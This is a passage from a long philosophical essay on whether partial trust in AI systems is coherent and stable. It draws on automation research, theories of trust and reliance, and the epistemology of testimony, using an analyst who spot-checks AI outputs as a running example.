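# Is partial trust in an AI system coherent and stable?

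## What partial trust means, and what would make it coherent or stable

Partial trust in an AI system lies between acting on everything the system produces and not using it at all. A lawyer who lets a chatbot summarise cases but looks up every citation trusts it partially, as does a programmer who runs AI-written code after reading only the parts that touch a customer database. Commercial chatbot providers encourage something similar. They disclose that their systems can make mistakes and advise users to check important information, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The same paper argues that long use of AI weakens the abilities that checking requires. If that is right, people who start out checking may not keep doing it.

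*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed decades of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, and began with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

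A chatbot produces one output for each query, and the user then decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries a task through many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as it goes and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. Some agents show an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission before the agent takes an action. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a "Manual" mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in recent versions start by default in a different mode, in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user. How much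 a person checks therefore depends partly on a setting that someone else chose.

Checking an agent also differs from checking a chatbot, because the user approves or rejects one proposed action after another, often without a clear view of the plan behind them, instead of examining a finished answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that can follow, in which people keep approving actions but stop examining them closely.

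### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Trust is an attitude toward a system that disposes a person to rely on it without questioning it each time. People often use the two words interchangeably, but many philosophers would not call every case of reliance trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on a chair to hold us and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. Most of these philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from Katherine Hawley. They disagree about what the factor is, and some conclude that people can rely on an AI but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Psychologists and engineers mostly use a less demanding definition. For Lee and See, trust is the attitude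 that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

Even on the thin notion, trust and reliance do not always go together. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and of people who call AI untrustworthy but then revise their moral judgements on its advice.

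The gap between how much people say they trust an AI and how much they rely on it matters most after the AI makes a mistake. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, examined six studies and concluded that a fall in reported trust does not reliably bring an equal fall in reliance. That is a small sample, and only one of the studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors; in that one, reliance fell less than the trust ratings did. Still, the finding is reason enough not to assume that people who say "I only trust it up to a point" limit their reliance accordingly.

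### Degree, domain and procedure

Partial trust in an AI system can mean at least three things. It can be a degree of confidence ("I am 80% confident in it"), trust limited to certain domains ("I trust it for code, not for law"), or a checking procedure ("I check one answer in five").

Trust limited by domain is the most familiar of these, because it is how people usually trust one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Lee and See call the equivalent for machines functional specificity. A person's trust has high functional specificity when it matches the strengths and weaknesses of a system's separate functions, and low specificity when it rests on one overall impression of the system.

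Describing how a user checks an AI system's outputs takes two numbers. The checking rate is the share of outputs that the user verifies before acting on them. The detection rate is how often a check of a wrong output catches the error. A user with a high checking rate and a low detection rate looks diligent but achieves little, which is the problem with approving an agent's actions while only half paying attention. A checking procedure also doesn't necessarily express an attitude. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that, for some users, checking a chatbot is simply a routine that isn't closely connected to how much they trust it.

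Setting one of these limits does not determine the others. Someone who is 80% confident in a system's answers might check none of them when choosing a film but all of them when calculating a drug dose. How much checking a given level of confidence calls for depends on the time and money a check takes, its chance of catching an error, and the harm an uncaught error would do.

A running example will help keep these apart. An analyst at a consulting firm gives an AI system 100 tasks a week, which involve extracting figures from company accounts, writing short pieces of code, and summarizing contracts. Some of the results will be wrong, and she doesn't know in advance which. Checking everything thoroughly would use up much of the time the system saves her, but sending a client a wrong result is worse than spending time on a check, sometimes far worse. She has to decide which results to verify.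 Suppose she checks 20 of the 100, a checking rate of 20%. If five results are wrong and she picks her 20 at random, she can expect to check one of the five and act on the other four.

Her partial trust can have all three limits at once. She may be surer of the code than of the contract summaries, and so check a few scripts and every summary. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on calibration, the match between how far a user relies on a system and how reliable it is on that kind of task. Lee and See apply the word to trust rather than reliance, but the idea works for both. Calibration has to be judged separately for each kind of task. If the system gets 98% of the code right and 70% of the contract summaries, a uniform policy based on its average record would lead her to check too much code and too few summaries.

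### Coherence and stability

Partial trust is coherent if a person's attitudes and actions fit together at a given time. Suppose the analyst thinks a contract summary has a 30% chance of being wrong, knows that an error would lose the client, and could check the summary in five minutes. If she sends it off unread, her actions do not fit her beliefs. The same is true if she checks only the results that look odd while believing that the system's mistakes look exactly like its correct answers.

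Checking only a sample is not enough to invite this complaint. An auditor who pulls 50 invoices out of 5,000 has not contradicted herself about the other 4,950. A harder objection is that checking and trusting exclude each other. If you trust a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follow the car the whole way, it seems that you did not trust the friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that monitoring may begin to reduce trust only past some threshold. In any case, the objection concerns only whether "trust" is the right name for what the analyst does, and her sampling might be sensible under another name.

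Partial trust is stable if it lasts. For example, someone who checks 20 of an AI system's results a week would still be doing so next spring, even if no manager were counting. Trust that is coherent is not necessarily stable. A well-reasoned policy can lapse within a month because each check feels like a waste, while a poorly reasoned habit can last for years.

Her reliance can be placed on a scale from 0, where she has stopped using the system, to 1, where she acts on every result without checking it. Partial trust is everything in between, including using the system but verifying all of its work.

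A level on this line is a stable equilibrium if she returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose she is at 0.8. A run of good results raises her to 0.85. Then a wrong figure reaches a client, she becomes more cautious, and some weeks later she is back near 0.8. This requires something that pushes her down when she rises above 0.8 and up when she falls below it. A level can also be balanced but unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, in which case the first push in either direction determines where she ends up.

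Drift is a gradual change in reliance or checking that nobody decided on. The analyst checks 20 results in January, 17 in March under a deadline, and 9 by June, without ever deciding on 9. People often suspect that drift comes from complacency, which means monitoring a system less when it has usually been right.

A trap is a level of reliance that keeps the user from seeing the evidence that would lead them to change it. Very low and very high reliance could both be traps, and Lee and See describe the feedback loop that could lead to each. People are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, and without using it they learn little about what it can do, so their trust has no chance to grow. People may monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing even when faults occasionally occur. A small difference in initial trust may therefore have a large effect. If one operator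 starts with slightly more trust and switches the automation on, while another starts with slightly less and keeps to manual control, their later experience pushes their levels of trust further apart.

How easily a person can move away from very low or very high trust depends on what evidence they still see. Lee and See distinguish automation that supplies information, such as a display that marks possible targets, from automation that acts, such as a pump controller. An operator can watch the display and judge it without following it, but can watch the controller work only when it is in control. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to return to a chatbot after a bad experience than to an agent, because users can read an answer without acting on it but learn what an agent can do mainly by letting it act. When trust is very high, much depends on whether users notice errors without checking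 for them. They will notice when a script crashes, but may not discover a misread clause in a contract for years.

Trust does not always move toward the extremes. Lee and See also report that operators' trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers, and that when a fault persists, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. Stable partial trust would look roughly like this, at least for faults that operators notice and can learn to predict.

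It can be reasonable to rely fully on a system, such as a pocket calculator, or to decline to use one that gets most things wrong. Over-reliance is narrower than full reliance, and means accepting outputs that one should have checked or rejected. Disuse, a term Parasuraman and Riley gave its technical sense in 1997, means giving up a system that would have helped. They observed that false alarms are a common cause of it. Correcting one of these faults may cause the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on how risk warnings affect people who ask chatbots health questions, cites earlier evidence that lowering trust may produce total avoidance instead of better judgement.

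### Drift and justified change

A user can have good reason to check an AI system less often. Suppose a new version of the system cuts the error rate in the analyst's results from 10% to 1%. With 20 random checks a week, she used to find about two wrong results a week, and now she finds about one every five weeks. If she moves some of her checking time to other work, she is responding to the evidence, and it would be odd to call her trust unstable.

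Someone who checks an AI system's work less often may be adjusting to its reliability or may simply have drifted, and the two may look the same from outside. A person who has adjusted can say what changed, and would check more again if results got worse or the tasks got harder. She may not know she is checking less if she has drifted, and less checking also makes it harder for her to notice a decline. A stable policy of partial trust can therefore let the rate of checking change, as long as enough checking remains to tell when it should.

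Drift and adjustment are usually hard to separate in real usage. Claude Code has come to work for longer stretches on its own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's own figures, lists growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and improvements in the product as possible contributors. The Decoder also reports that more experienced users give the agent more autonomy, while new users automatically approve every action in only about 20% of sessions. That difference alone is not enough to tell whether the experienced users have drifted or adjusted.

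### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether a set of attitudes is contradictory or unreasonable, but not how many people hold those attitudes or for how long. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about costs, error rates and learning. A model can prove that a middle level of checking would be stable under certain conditions without showing whether any office meets them.

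Laboratory experiments are the best way to find causes, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and can vary one thing at a time. But their participants are seldom much like the analyst. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Fike and colleagues also warn that researchers can learn little from a single error in a single session about how reliance changes over repeated use.

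Usage logs cover real work, sometimes over months, but only the part that passes through the system. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable chatbot answers, and found that 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. This figure is not a checking rate, because it includes people who merely asked the same chatbot whether it was sure and misses anyone who silently opened another source. The logs also don't show whether a challenge was correct. Surveys and interviews can capture the private doubts and off-screen checks that logs miss, but they depend on people's accounts of themselves, which their behaviour may contradict. Trials of rules intended to sustain checking come closest to answering the practical question. A trial can show that a rule worked in one workplace while somebody was paying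 attention to it, but a longer follow-up is needed to show whether people keep checking after that attention ends.

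## Philosophical arguments on whether trust can be partial

On several well-known philosophical accounts of trust, the analyst who checks 20 of her AI system's 100 results each week does not trust it, because she keeps checking. She would probably say that she trusts it up to a point. These accounts are mostly about trust in people, such as babysitters, friends and spouses. Whether their arguments apply to the analyst depends on what kind of checking they consider incompatible with trust, and on whether software is the kind of thing anyone can trust.

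### The argument that checking excludes trust

Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), which shaped the modern debate, calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (Gordon 2022) collects later versions of this idea, including an example from Wanderer and Townsend in which parents watch their babysitter through a remote video feed. It is natural to say that these parents are watching because they do not trust the babysitter.

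Thinking too hard about someone's reliability may undermine trust in them, just as monitoring them with a camera can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between trusting a person and reflecting on whether one should, which Wanderer and Townsend tried to resolve. Trusting someone means accepting a risk that they will let you down. A person who reflects in order to eliminate that risk may succeed, but she is then relying on her prediction of the other person's behaviour instead of trusting them.

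Pamela Hieronymi argues that full-fledged trust requires believing that the other person will do what they are trusted to do, and that the usefulness of trusting is no evidence that they will. Suppose two people each tell a friend a secret, and both friends give it away. The first person fully believed the friend would keep it, while the second had doubts but told the friend anyway, perhaps to build up the friendship or because there was nobody better to tell. Hieronymi thinks the second betrayal is smaller because there was "less trust to betray". Someone who uses a chatbot because it saves an hour a day, while doubting many of its answers, is in the same position as the second person.

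This supports the charge of incoherence less than it seems to. If the doubtful storyteller gave less trust, trust comes in degrees, and a person can trust only a little. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, also disputes Hieronymi's evidence. He changes the first version of the story so that the confidence is total but completely irrational, and points out that this does not make the betrayal worse. Hieronymi notes that people can fairly complain when others trust them without believing in them. Carter answers that a teenager in that position could just as fairly thank the person who trusted them.

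Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* supports the argument most directly. Nguyen argues that to trust a source of information on a subject is to have an unquestioning attitude toward what it says on that subject. This attitude combines a disposition to accept the source's output immediately with a disposition to deflect questions about whether to keep accepting it. Nguyen distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes. If she tests the ground before each step, she still relies on it when she puts her weight down, but she does not trust it. Similarly, an analyst who checks every summary against the original contract before sending it relies on the summaries without trusting them.

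Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To trust something with a task is, among other things, not to check whether it does the task properly.
2. Someone who partially trusts an AI system checks some of its work.
3. Therefore, partial trust is not trust.

The second step doesn't follow directly from the first. In Gordon's strict version of the first step, someone who monitors another person on a particular task at a particular time is not trusting them with that task at that time. So the analyst does not trust the system with the 20 results she checks, but this implies nothing about the other 80. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to treat the whole week's work as a single task. The babysitter case gives this some support, because few people would say that parents who watched the video feed for only ten minutes of a four-hour evening trusted the babysitter for the rest of it. But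 the argument still depends heavily on the first step, which several philosophers have given reasons to weaken or reject.

### How much checking trust can survive

Nguyen supplied the best case for the first step but does not accept its strict form, because a disposition can persist while something briefly overrides it. Nguyen describes trusting a friend on all film trivia, then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the cast of one film. Questioning that claim does not end the trust, because the general tendency to accept what the friend says remains. People also hold such dispositions more or less firmly, so they can trust more or less unreservedly.

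That covers an analyst who looks up a revenue figure because it is ten times last year's. It fits random sampling less well. Someone who checks every fifth result has no particular reason to doubt the ones she picks. Her standing plan to question 20% of the results looks more like a weak disposition to accept them than a strong one that is occasionally overridden.

Nguyen's distinction between questioning a source in general and questioning each thing it delivers helps more here. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher called Esi, who studies how fallible memory is and admits that her own is fallible too. She still trusts her memory as long as she does not question particular memories, such as what she had for breakfast or when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, the analyst could send all the results as they arrive and on Friday pull 20 of them to estimate the system's error rate. She accepted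 each result at the time, and her question on Friday is about the system in general. If she instead holds 20 results back until she has verified them, she is questioning those particular results. The Friday audit therefore fits better with Nguyen's definition, but it protects clients less, because by Friday they already have any wrong figures.

Timing is also central to *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (Ólafsson 2025). Suppose one member of a household trusts another to hang up the washing before bed, and in the morning sees that it is hanging. Ólafsson calls this confirmation monitoring, and argues that it is part of the successful completion of this kind of trust. Without it, the person has no good reason to trust more. In another of Ólafsson's examples, an office worker gives a colleague $50 in cash for a charity that never confirms individual donations. The worker can go on trusting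 the colleague, but has learned nothing that would justify handing over more next time. If the charity telephoned to confirm every donation, the worker would have that justification. By the same reasoning, a year of contract summaries that nobody compared with the contracts is not a record of success, and gives the analyst no evidence for trusting the summaries more.

Ólafsson also describes how supervision can make up for a shortfall in trust. In one example, a sick dog needs medicine on a strict schedule, and its owner would not leave it alone with anyone. The owner would leave it with a close friend under some supervision, but not with an acquaintance even then. The owner trusts the friend somewhat, but not enough for the task without supervision. People do something similar when they let an AI agent work on their files but keep the approval prompts switched on.

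Gordon goes further and argues that monitoring can help produce trust. In her main example, Alice discovers that her partner, Sam, has had an affair, and they decide to stay together. Gordon draws on the couples therapy literature, in which therapists often support a period of checking, with open access to phones and evidence of where the unfaithful partner has been. The betrayed partner has little reason to rely on promises at this stage, so she needs something she can see for herself. Gordon thinks it at least as plausible that Alice keeps some trust in Sam throughout as that she loses all of it and later regains it. If she does keep some, she trusts and monitors him at the same time, which contradicts the strict version of the first step. Gordon suggests that Alice differs from the parents with the camera because she monitors Sam partly to restore trust.

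In another of Gordon's examples, a new CIA recruit has passed every test, but because lives are at stake, an experienced colleague shadows her until she has shown that she is competent. The agency demands more evidence before it trusts people with dangerous work, even when nobody has betrayed anyone. A firm might reasonably treat a new AI system the same way.

In both examples, though, the monitoring is temporary. The experienced colleague stops shadowing the recruit. The therapists Gordon cites want the checking to taper off, and some recommend a time limit so that the couple does not settle permanently into the roles of guard and suspect. Gordon's argument therefore supports partial trust as a stage on the way to fuller trust. It gives less support to someone who plans to check one result in five for as long as she uses the system. A time limit is partly meant to spare the monitored partner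 frustration and lost autonomy, which is not a concern with software that extracts figures from accounts. But if monitoring is compatible with trust because it aims at fuller trust later, a permanent checking policy needs another defence.

Carter distinguishes between two kinds of precaution. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance, which limits the damage if the teenager crashes, or send a team along, which makes a crash less likely. Carter argues that the first is compatible with trust, since the parent is still open to betrayal, and that it differs importantly from the second. People who use AI agents can often take the first kind of precaution without examining anything the agent does. They can have it work on a copy of the files, keep backups, or limit how much money it can spend.

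But Carter concedes that the distinction helps less when someone is deciding whether to take another person's word. The obvious precaution is to look for more evidence that the statement is true, but someone who does that no longer seems to be taking the speaker's word for it. Most checking of chatbot answers involves looking for such evidence. (Whether a chatbot gives its word at all is a question for the philosophy of testimony.) Carter's distinction is therefore much more useful to someone supervising an agent than to someone looking up a chatbot's citations.

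In later work that Ólafsson cites, Carter holds that monitoring conflicts with trust to the degree that it aims to remove all but negligible risks of betrayal. The analyst's random checks fall far short of that, since they miss most of the system's errors. By this standard, a modest rate of checking is compatible with a good deal of trust, but verifying everything is not.

Whether a check undermines trust also depends on the reason for it. Gordon describes a person who trusts a relative with a job and then, by coincidence, cannot avoid seeing the relative do it. Watching does not harm the trust if no suspicion is involved. Ólafsson similarly argues that the intention to take precautions undermines trust, rather than the precautions themselves. An analyst who verifies 20 results because her firm requires it of everyone, or because a random number generator picked them, may be no more suspicious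 of the system than the person in Gordon's example is of the relative.

### Tasks, and the gap between trust and distrust

These replies try to show that checking is compatible with trust. Two other replies do not address that question. The first is that trust limited by domain needs no special defence. Most philosophers define trust as a relation between two parties and a task, which makes the limit part of trust itself. Nguyen agrees that trust nearly always has such a limit, even if nobody states it.

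Some philosophers think that trusting a person as a whole is more basic than trusting them with a task. Paul Faulkner's example is an infant, who trusts its mother with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would analyse as loving a person *for* some purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dispute about which kind of trust explains the other. Neither side denies that people also trust each other with particular tasks, so partial trust by domain is possible on either view.

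However, dividing trust by task works only for differences the user can see in advance, such as the difference between a script and a contract. Some of the contract summaries are right and some are wrong, and the analyst cannot sort them into two tasks before reading them. She still needs an attitude toward a batch that she expects to be mostly right.

The second reply is that the argument's conclusion is true but harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fairly uncontroversial that trust and distrust are exclusive but not exhaustive, although Faulkner disagrees. One cannot trust and distrust the same person about the same matter at the same time, but one can do neither, which Edna Ullmann-Margalit described as being "suspended between" the two. Katherine Hawley, who also holds that one can do neither, points out that distrust is more than a decision not to rely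 on someone. A person might leave a colleague out of a project because she is busy, without distrusting her.

Nguyen describes a state between trust and distrust. Nguyen trusts the sidewalk, distrusts icy ground, and has neither attitude toward the average hiking trail. On the trail, Nguyen may walk for some time without thinking about each step, but does not resist thinking about it when the path gets rough. This "non-trust" seems to describe many careful AI users well. They accept most answers and look more closely when something seems off, without committing to trust or distrust. If so, partial trust is not trust in Nguyen's sense, but it is still not contradictory.

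Another argument questions whether complete trust is reasonable. Russell Hardin held that a rational person estimates how likely someone is to prove trustworthy and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such a theory rational trust is always partial, because someone who trusts completely is not open to evidence against that trust. The encyclopedia lists this among the criticisms of the theory. The criticism may well be fair for trust between old friends, but it is much harder to see what is wrong with always being open to evidence that a piece of software is untrustworthy.

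### Whether people can trust software at all

The argument so far has assumed that the analyst could trust the system if only she stopped checking, but many philosophers would deny this. Baier thought that trust differs from reliance because trust can be betrayed. Suppose a neighbour passes your door at the same time every day, and you use this as a signal to leave for work. If the neighbour fails to appear one morning, you may be disappointed, but you have no grounds for complaint. If the neighbour had promised to knock, you could feel betrayed. On this view, we can rely on objects but cannot trust them.

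Later philosophers reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Karen Jones (1996) argued that trust includes optimism about the other's goodwill, so one can trust only things that have wills. Hawley argued that trust requires believing that the other has a commitment, and a shelf that drops a vase has not broken one. Jones counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills, and wrote that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. Her account may therefore allow for trust in some AI systems, though it is not obvious that an agent that plans and carries out a programming task has anything like goodwill toward the person who assigned it.

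Philosophers are still divided about this. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) applies the concept of honesty to AI systems and ties honesty to trust rather than to mere reliance. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp propose that an artefact's functions give it obligations and that it is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet them. The paper nevertheless doubts this proposal, on the grounds that a tool has no commitments or obligations of the kind that trustworthiness needs. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, rejects both the view that trust in autonomous systems is simply a mistake and the attempt to apply theories of "genuine" trust to them.

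Nguyen replies to Baier that people do feel betrayed by things without wills, such as their own failing memory. Survivors of earthquakes have written of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen explains the feeling by how closely the thing had become part of a person's thinking and acting. A collapsing shelf is only annoying, but a phone that scrolls at random or a calendar that silently drops appointments is a failure in something the person had come to use almost like one of their own faculties. Such trust can be in the object itself rather than its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and the maker's good intentions are not enough to decide the question. Nguyen accepts that trust in people's goodwill or commitments is another kind of trust.

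Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, compares these two families of theory and treats the choice between them as partly a decision about which concept would serve us best. Viehoff argues that the choice would matter little if everyone used the same concept and understood what it covered. But people use the word in different ways, and restricting trust to agents then has a drawback that its defenders have overlooked. If people cannot trust a machine, they cannot distrust it either, and they lose a natural way of saying that a diagnostic tool or a hiring algorithm does not deserve the role someone has given it.

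The dispute creates a problem for the incoherence argument. Suppose first that Baier is right and people can only rely on AI systems. Then the analyst never trusted hers, so the claim that checking destroys trust does not apply. Checking does not destroy reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers follow Holton in thinking that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. Hawley's claim that one either relies on a thing or does not is true of each result separately. Over a week, the analyst can consistently rely on 80 results without checking them and on the others only after checking.

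Even if people can trust software, the argument needs a theory that covers software and makes trust incompatible with checking. Viehoff describes two candidates besides Nguyen's. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define "simple trust" as being willing to rely on something, and planning to do so, without deliberately seeking or processing further information about whether it can do the job. This definition is strict enough for the argument, because someone who verifies a sample to find out how good the system is does not have simple trust in it. Philip Nickel's theory is less strict. It defines trusting an AI system as giving it discretion over something of value while expecting that it will, and should, serve its purpose. Nickel assigns the blame for failures to the system's designers. People often give discretion to others and review the results afterwards, so on this theory an analyst could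 trust her system and audit it.

The incoherence argument therefore succeeds against the analyst only if trust is defined roughly as Ferrario and colleagues define it, or by a stricter version of Nguyen's definition than Nguyen accepts. Even then, it shows only that her attitude should not be called "trust", and she has no reason to stop checking.

Some trust in AI may even depend on checking. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) examines a dispute between the philosophers Baron and Fan over systems whose workings nobody can explain. Baron holds that we can appropriately trust such a system if its record gives us sound inductive grounds, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, someone must verify that the system's past results were correct, and verify its results again when the system or the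 work changes.

### Trust that resists evidence

Partial trust can be coherent and still be hard to keep. The philosophical version of the claim that it drifts is that trust tends to resist evidence against it. Judith Baker argued in 1987 that trusting a friend can require ignoring signs of the friend's guilt. Jones compared trust with emotions, which direct attention toward whatever supports them. A trusting person notices signs that the trust is deserved, just as an angry person notices reasons to be angry. In "Trust, Distrust, and Affective Looping" (2019), Jones called this affective looping, which occurs when "a prior emotional state provides grounds for its own continuance". Distrust loops in the same way, so someone who already distrusts a person sees fresh grounds for distrust in whatever that person does.

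If people's attitudes to AI looped in the way Jones describes, partial trust would be hard to maintain. A user who leaned slightly toward trust would attribute an odd answer to her own misunderstanding and trust the system more, while one who leaned slightly toward distrust would take the same answer as proof that the system is useless. Lee and See described a similar feedback loop for operators of machinery, but their operators' trust diverged because they saw different evidence. Jones's looping could make trust diverge even between two people who see the same evidence.

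How much of this applies to software depends on where the resistance comes from. Baker's example involves loyalty to a friend, and nobody owes loyalty to a program that summarises contracts. Jones's 1996 theory concerns optimism toward beings with goodwill, which she thinks machinery lacks. But people can wrongly attribute goodwill to software, and someone who feels that a chatbot cares about her might explain away its mistakes much as she would a friend's. This kind of looping seems unlikely to be the main problem for the analyst and her spreadsheets.

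Arnon Keren's explanation does not rest on emotion. In his view, reasons to trust someone are also reasons against taking precautions, such as monitoring them or weighing the evidence about them, so a person who responds to those reasons will naturally miss some of the evidence against her trust. Software users have a similar but more mundane reason to skip checks, since each one takes time.

Nguyen's form of resistance carries over most easily to AI systems, because the theory already covers objects such as ropes and calendars. People have limited attention and can't question everything, so they settle some matters and require unusually strong reasons to reopen them. Nguyen stresses that this disposition works against deliberating at all, and doesn't make people misjudge the evidence once they have begun. A user who has stopped asking questions could therefore still respond properly to a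 wrong figure if a scheduled check put it in front of her, whereas a user caught in one of Jones's loops might see the same figure and find an excuse for it.

Nguyen also describes how careful reliance turns into trust. New climbers often know that modern ropes do not break in normal use but still cannot stop worrying about theirs. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has them jump off just above their last anchor point, over and over, until they are bored. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. This is an excellent result for ropes, but a user who reads one correct AI answer after another is going through much the same training, without having chosen it, on a system that may still get five results in 100 wrong. Experiments have to settle whether people monitor less after a run of good results, but Nguyen's account gives a reason to expect it even of sensible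 people.

The middle state of non-trust lacks this inertia. Someone who treats an AI system as Nguyen treats a hiking trail remains ready to question it whenever something looks wrong. That protects her from ignoring evidence, but nothing in the attitude itself makes it last. She will keep checking only while something prompts her to, and a wrong clause in a fluent contract summary may not look wrong.

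## The epistemology of testimony and how much weight an AI's word deserves

Suppose a contract summary gives 31 March as the date the contract ends, and the analyst believes this without opening the contract. Her only basis for the belief is the summary. Philosophers call a statement testimony if a hearer might believe it because someone said it, and they have long disagreed about when such a belief is justified. They had human speakers in mind, but each of their answers implies a different version of partial trust in an AI system.

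### Earning the right to believe

David Hume thought we should believe other people only because we have observed that their reports usually fit the facts. Thomas Reid held that children rightly believe what adults tell them long before they have made any such observations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern debate to these two.

Reductionists follow Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated reason to think the testimony false. Global reductionists look for reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. Their opponents reply that testimony is too varied for this, since your friends are probably very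 reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. The analyst's system varies too, and is better at code than at contract summaries. Local reductionists instead require reasons to think this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

For a local reductionist, partial trust in an AI system would mean believing it only about the kinds of task on which one has evidence that it is usually right. The analyst's checks would then entitle her to believe the results she leaves unchecked, which is nearly the opposite of the view that checking excludes trust. But the ban on using testimony as evidence is severe, because it rules out both a developer's published test score and a second chatbot's verdict on the first. Opponents of global reductionism describe a similar circle, in which a hearer checks Alice's word against Bill's, Bill's against Carly's, and Carly's against Alice's. The analyst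 can escape by reading some contracts herself, but someone who asks a chatbot about medieval history usually can't check the answer without relying on more testimony.

Local reductionism may also be too demanding for ordinary life. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Anti-reductionists conclude that hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. On this view, partially trusting an AI system means believing each output unless something counts against it. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) suggests that users are probably in roughly this position whenever a chatbot answers without citing sources.

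The presumption may not extend to AI. Reid based it on people's tendencies to tell the truth, to believe others, and to have some sense of when a speaker shouldn't be trusted. These tendencies are no reason to expect a language model's answers to be true. Its developers may have trained it to be accurate, but a user needs evidence of how far they succeeded, as reductionists argue for testimony in general. It is also unclear whether a notice that the system can make mistakes counts as a reason for doubt, since it applies equally to every answer. If the notice cancels the presumption, the user isn't entitled to accept any answer by default, but if it doesn't, she goes on believing contract summaries of which 30% are wrong.

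Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to anti-reductionism involves a notebook that aliens drop on their way past. It seems to be in English, and it seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens use these words as we do, or that they are not joking. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it. (Some anti-reductionists simply disagree.)

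Lackey's own hybrid view requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have some positive reasons, though only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. Applied to AI, this means that whether a user's trust is justified depends partly on the system's reliability, which she cannot see. Suppose the analyst's only reasons for trusting her system on code and on contracts are that her colleagues use it for both and her first few results looked fine. If the system is reliable on code but not on contracts, she could be justified in believing it only about the code, without being able to tell the difference. That may seem unfair to her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to theories that make justification depend on the speaker's reliability. In its example, a driver who hears one traffic report from a reliable stranger and another from an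 unreliable one, with no reason to prefer either, seems equally justified in believing both. Still, a client who receives the wrong end date will care more about whether the system was reliable than whether the analyst was blameless.

### Signs of an untrustworthy speaker

In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argued that hearers have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. She thought that anyone who grants hearers a presumptive right to believe what they are told has to give up this duty. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that anti-reductionists, who grant this right, can also require hearers to be sensitive to such signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the two sides still disagree about more than a label. Both assume that there are signs an attentive hearer can notice.

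Philosophers disagree about how well people can tell when a human speaker's statement is false. Some cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at it, while others read the evidence differently. When the speaker is a machine, the usual signs of unreliability may mean nothing. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes a description of Google Duplex, a system that made telephone calls. Duplex said "um" and "uh" and drew out its words as though it needed time to think, although it produced its replies instantly. A person's hesitation can be a sign of doubt, but Duplex hesitated because its designers wanted it to sound natural.

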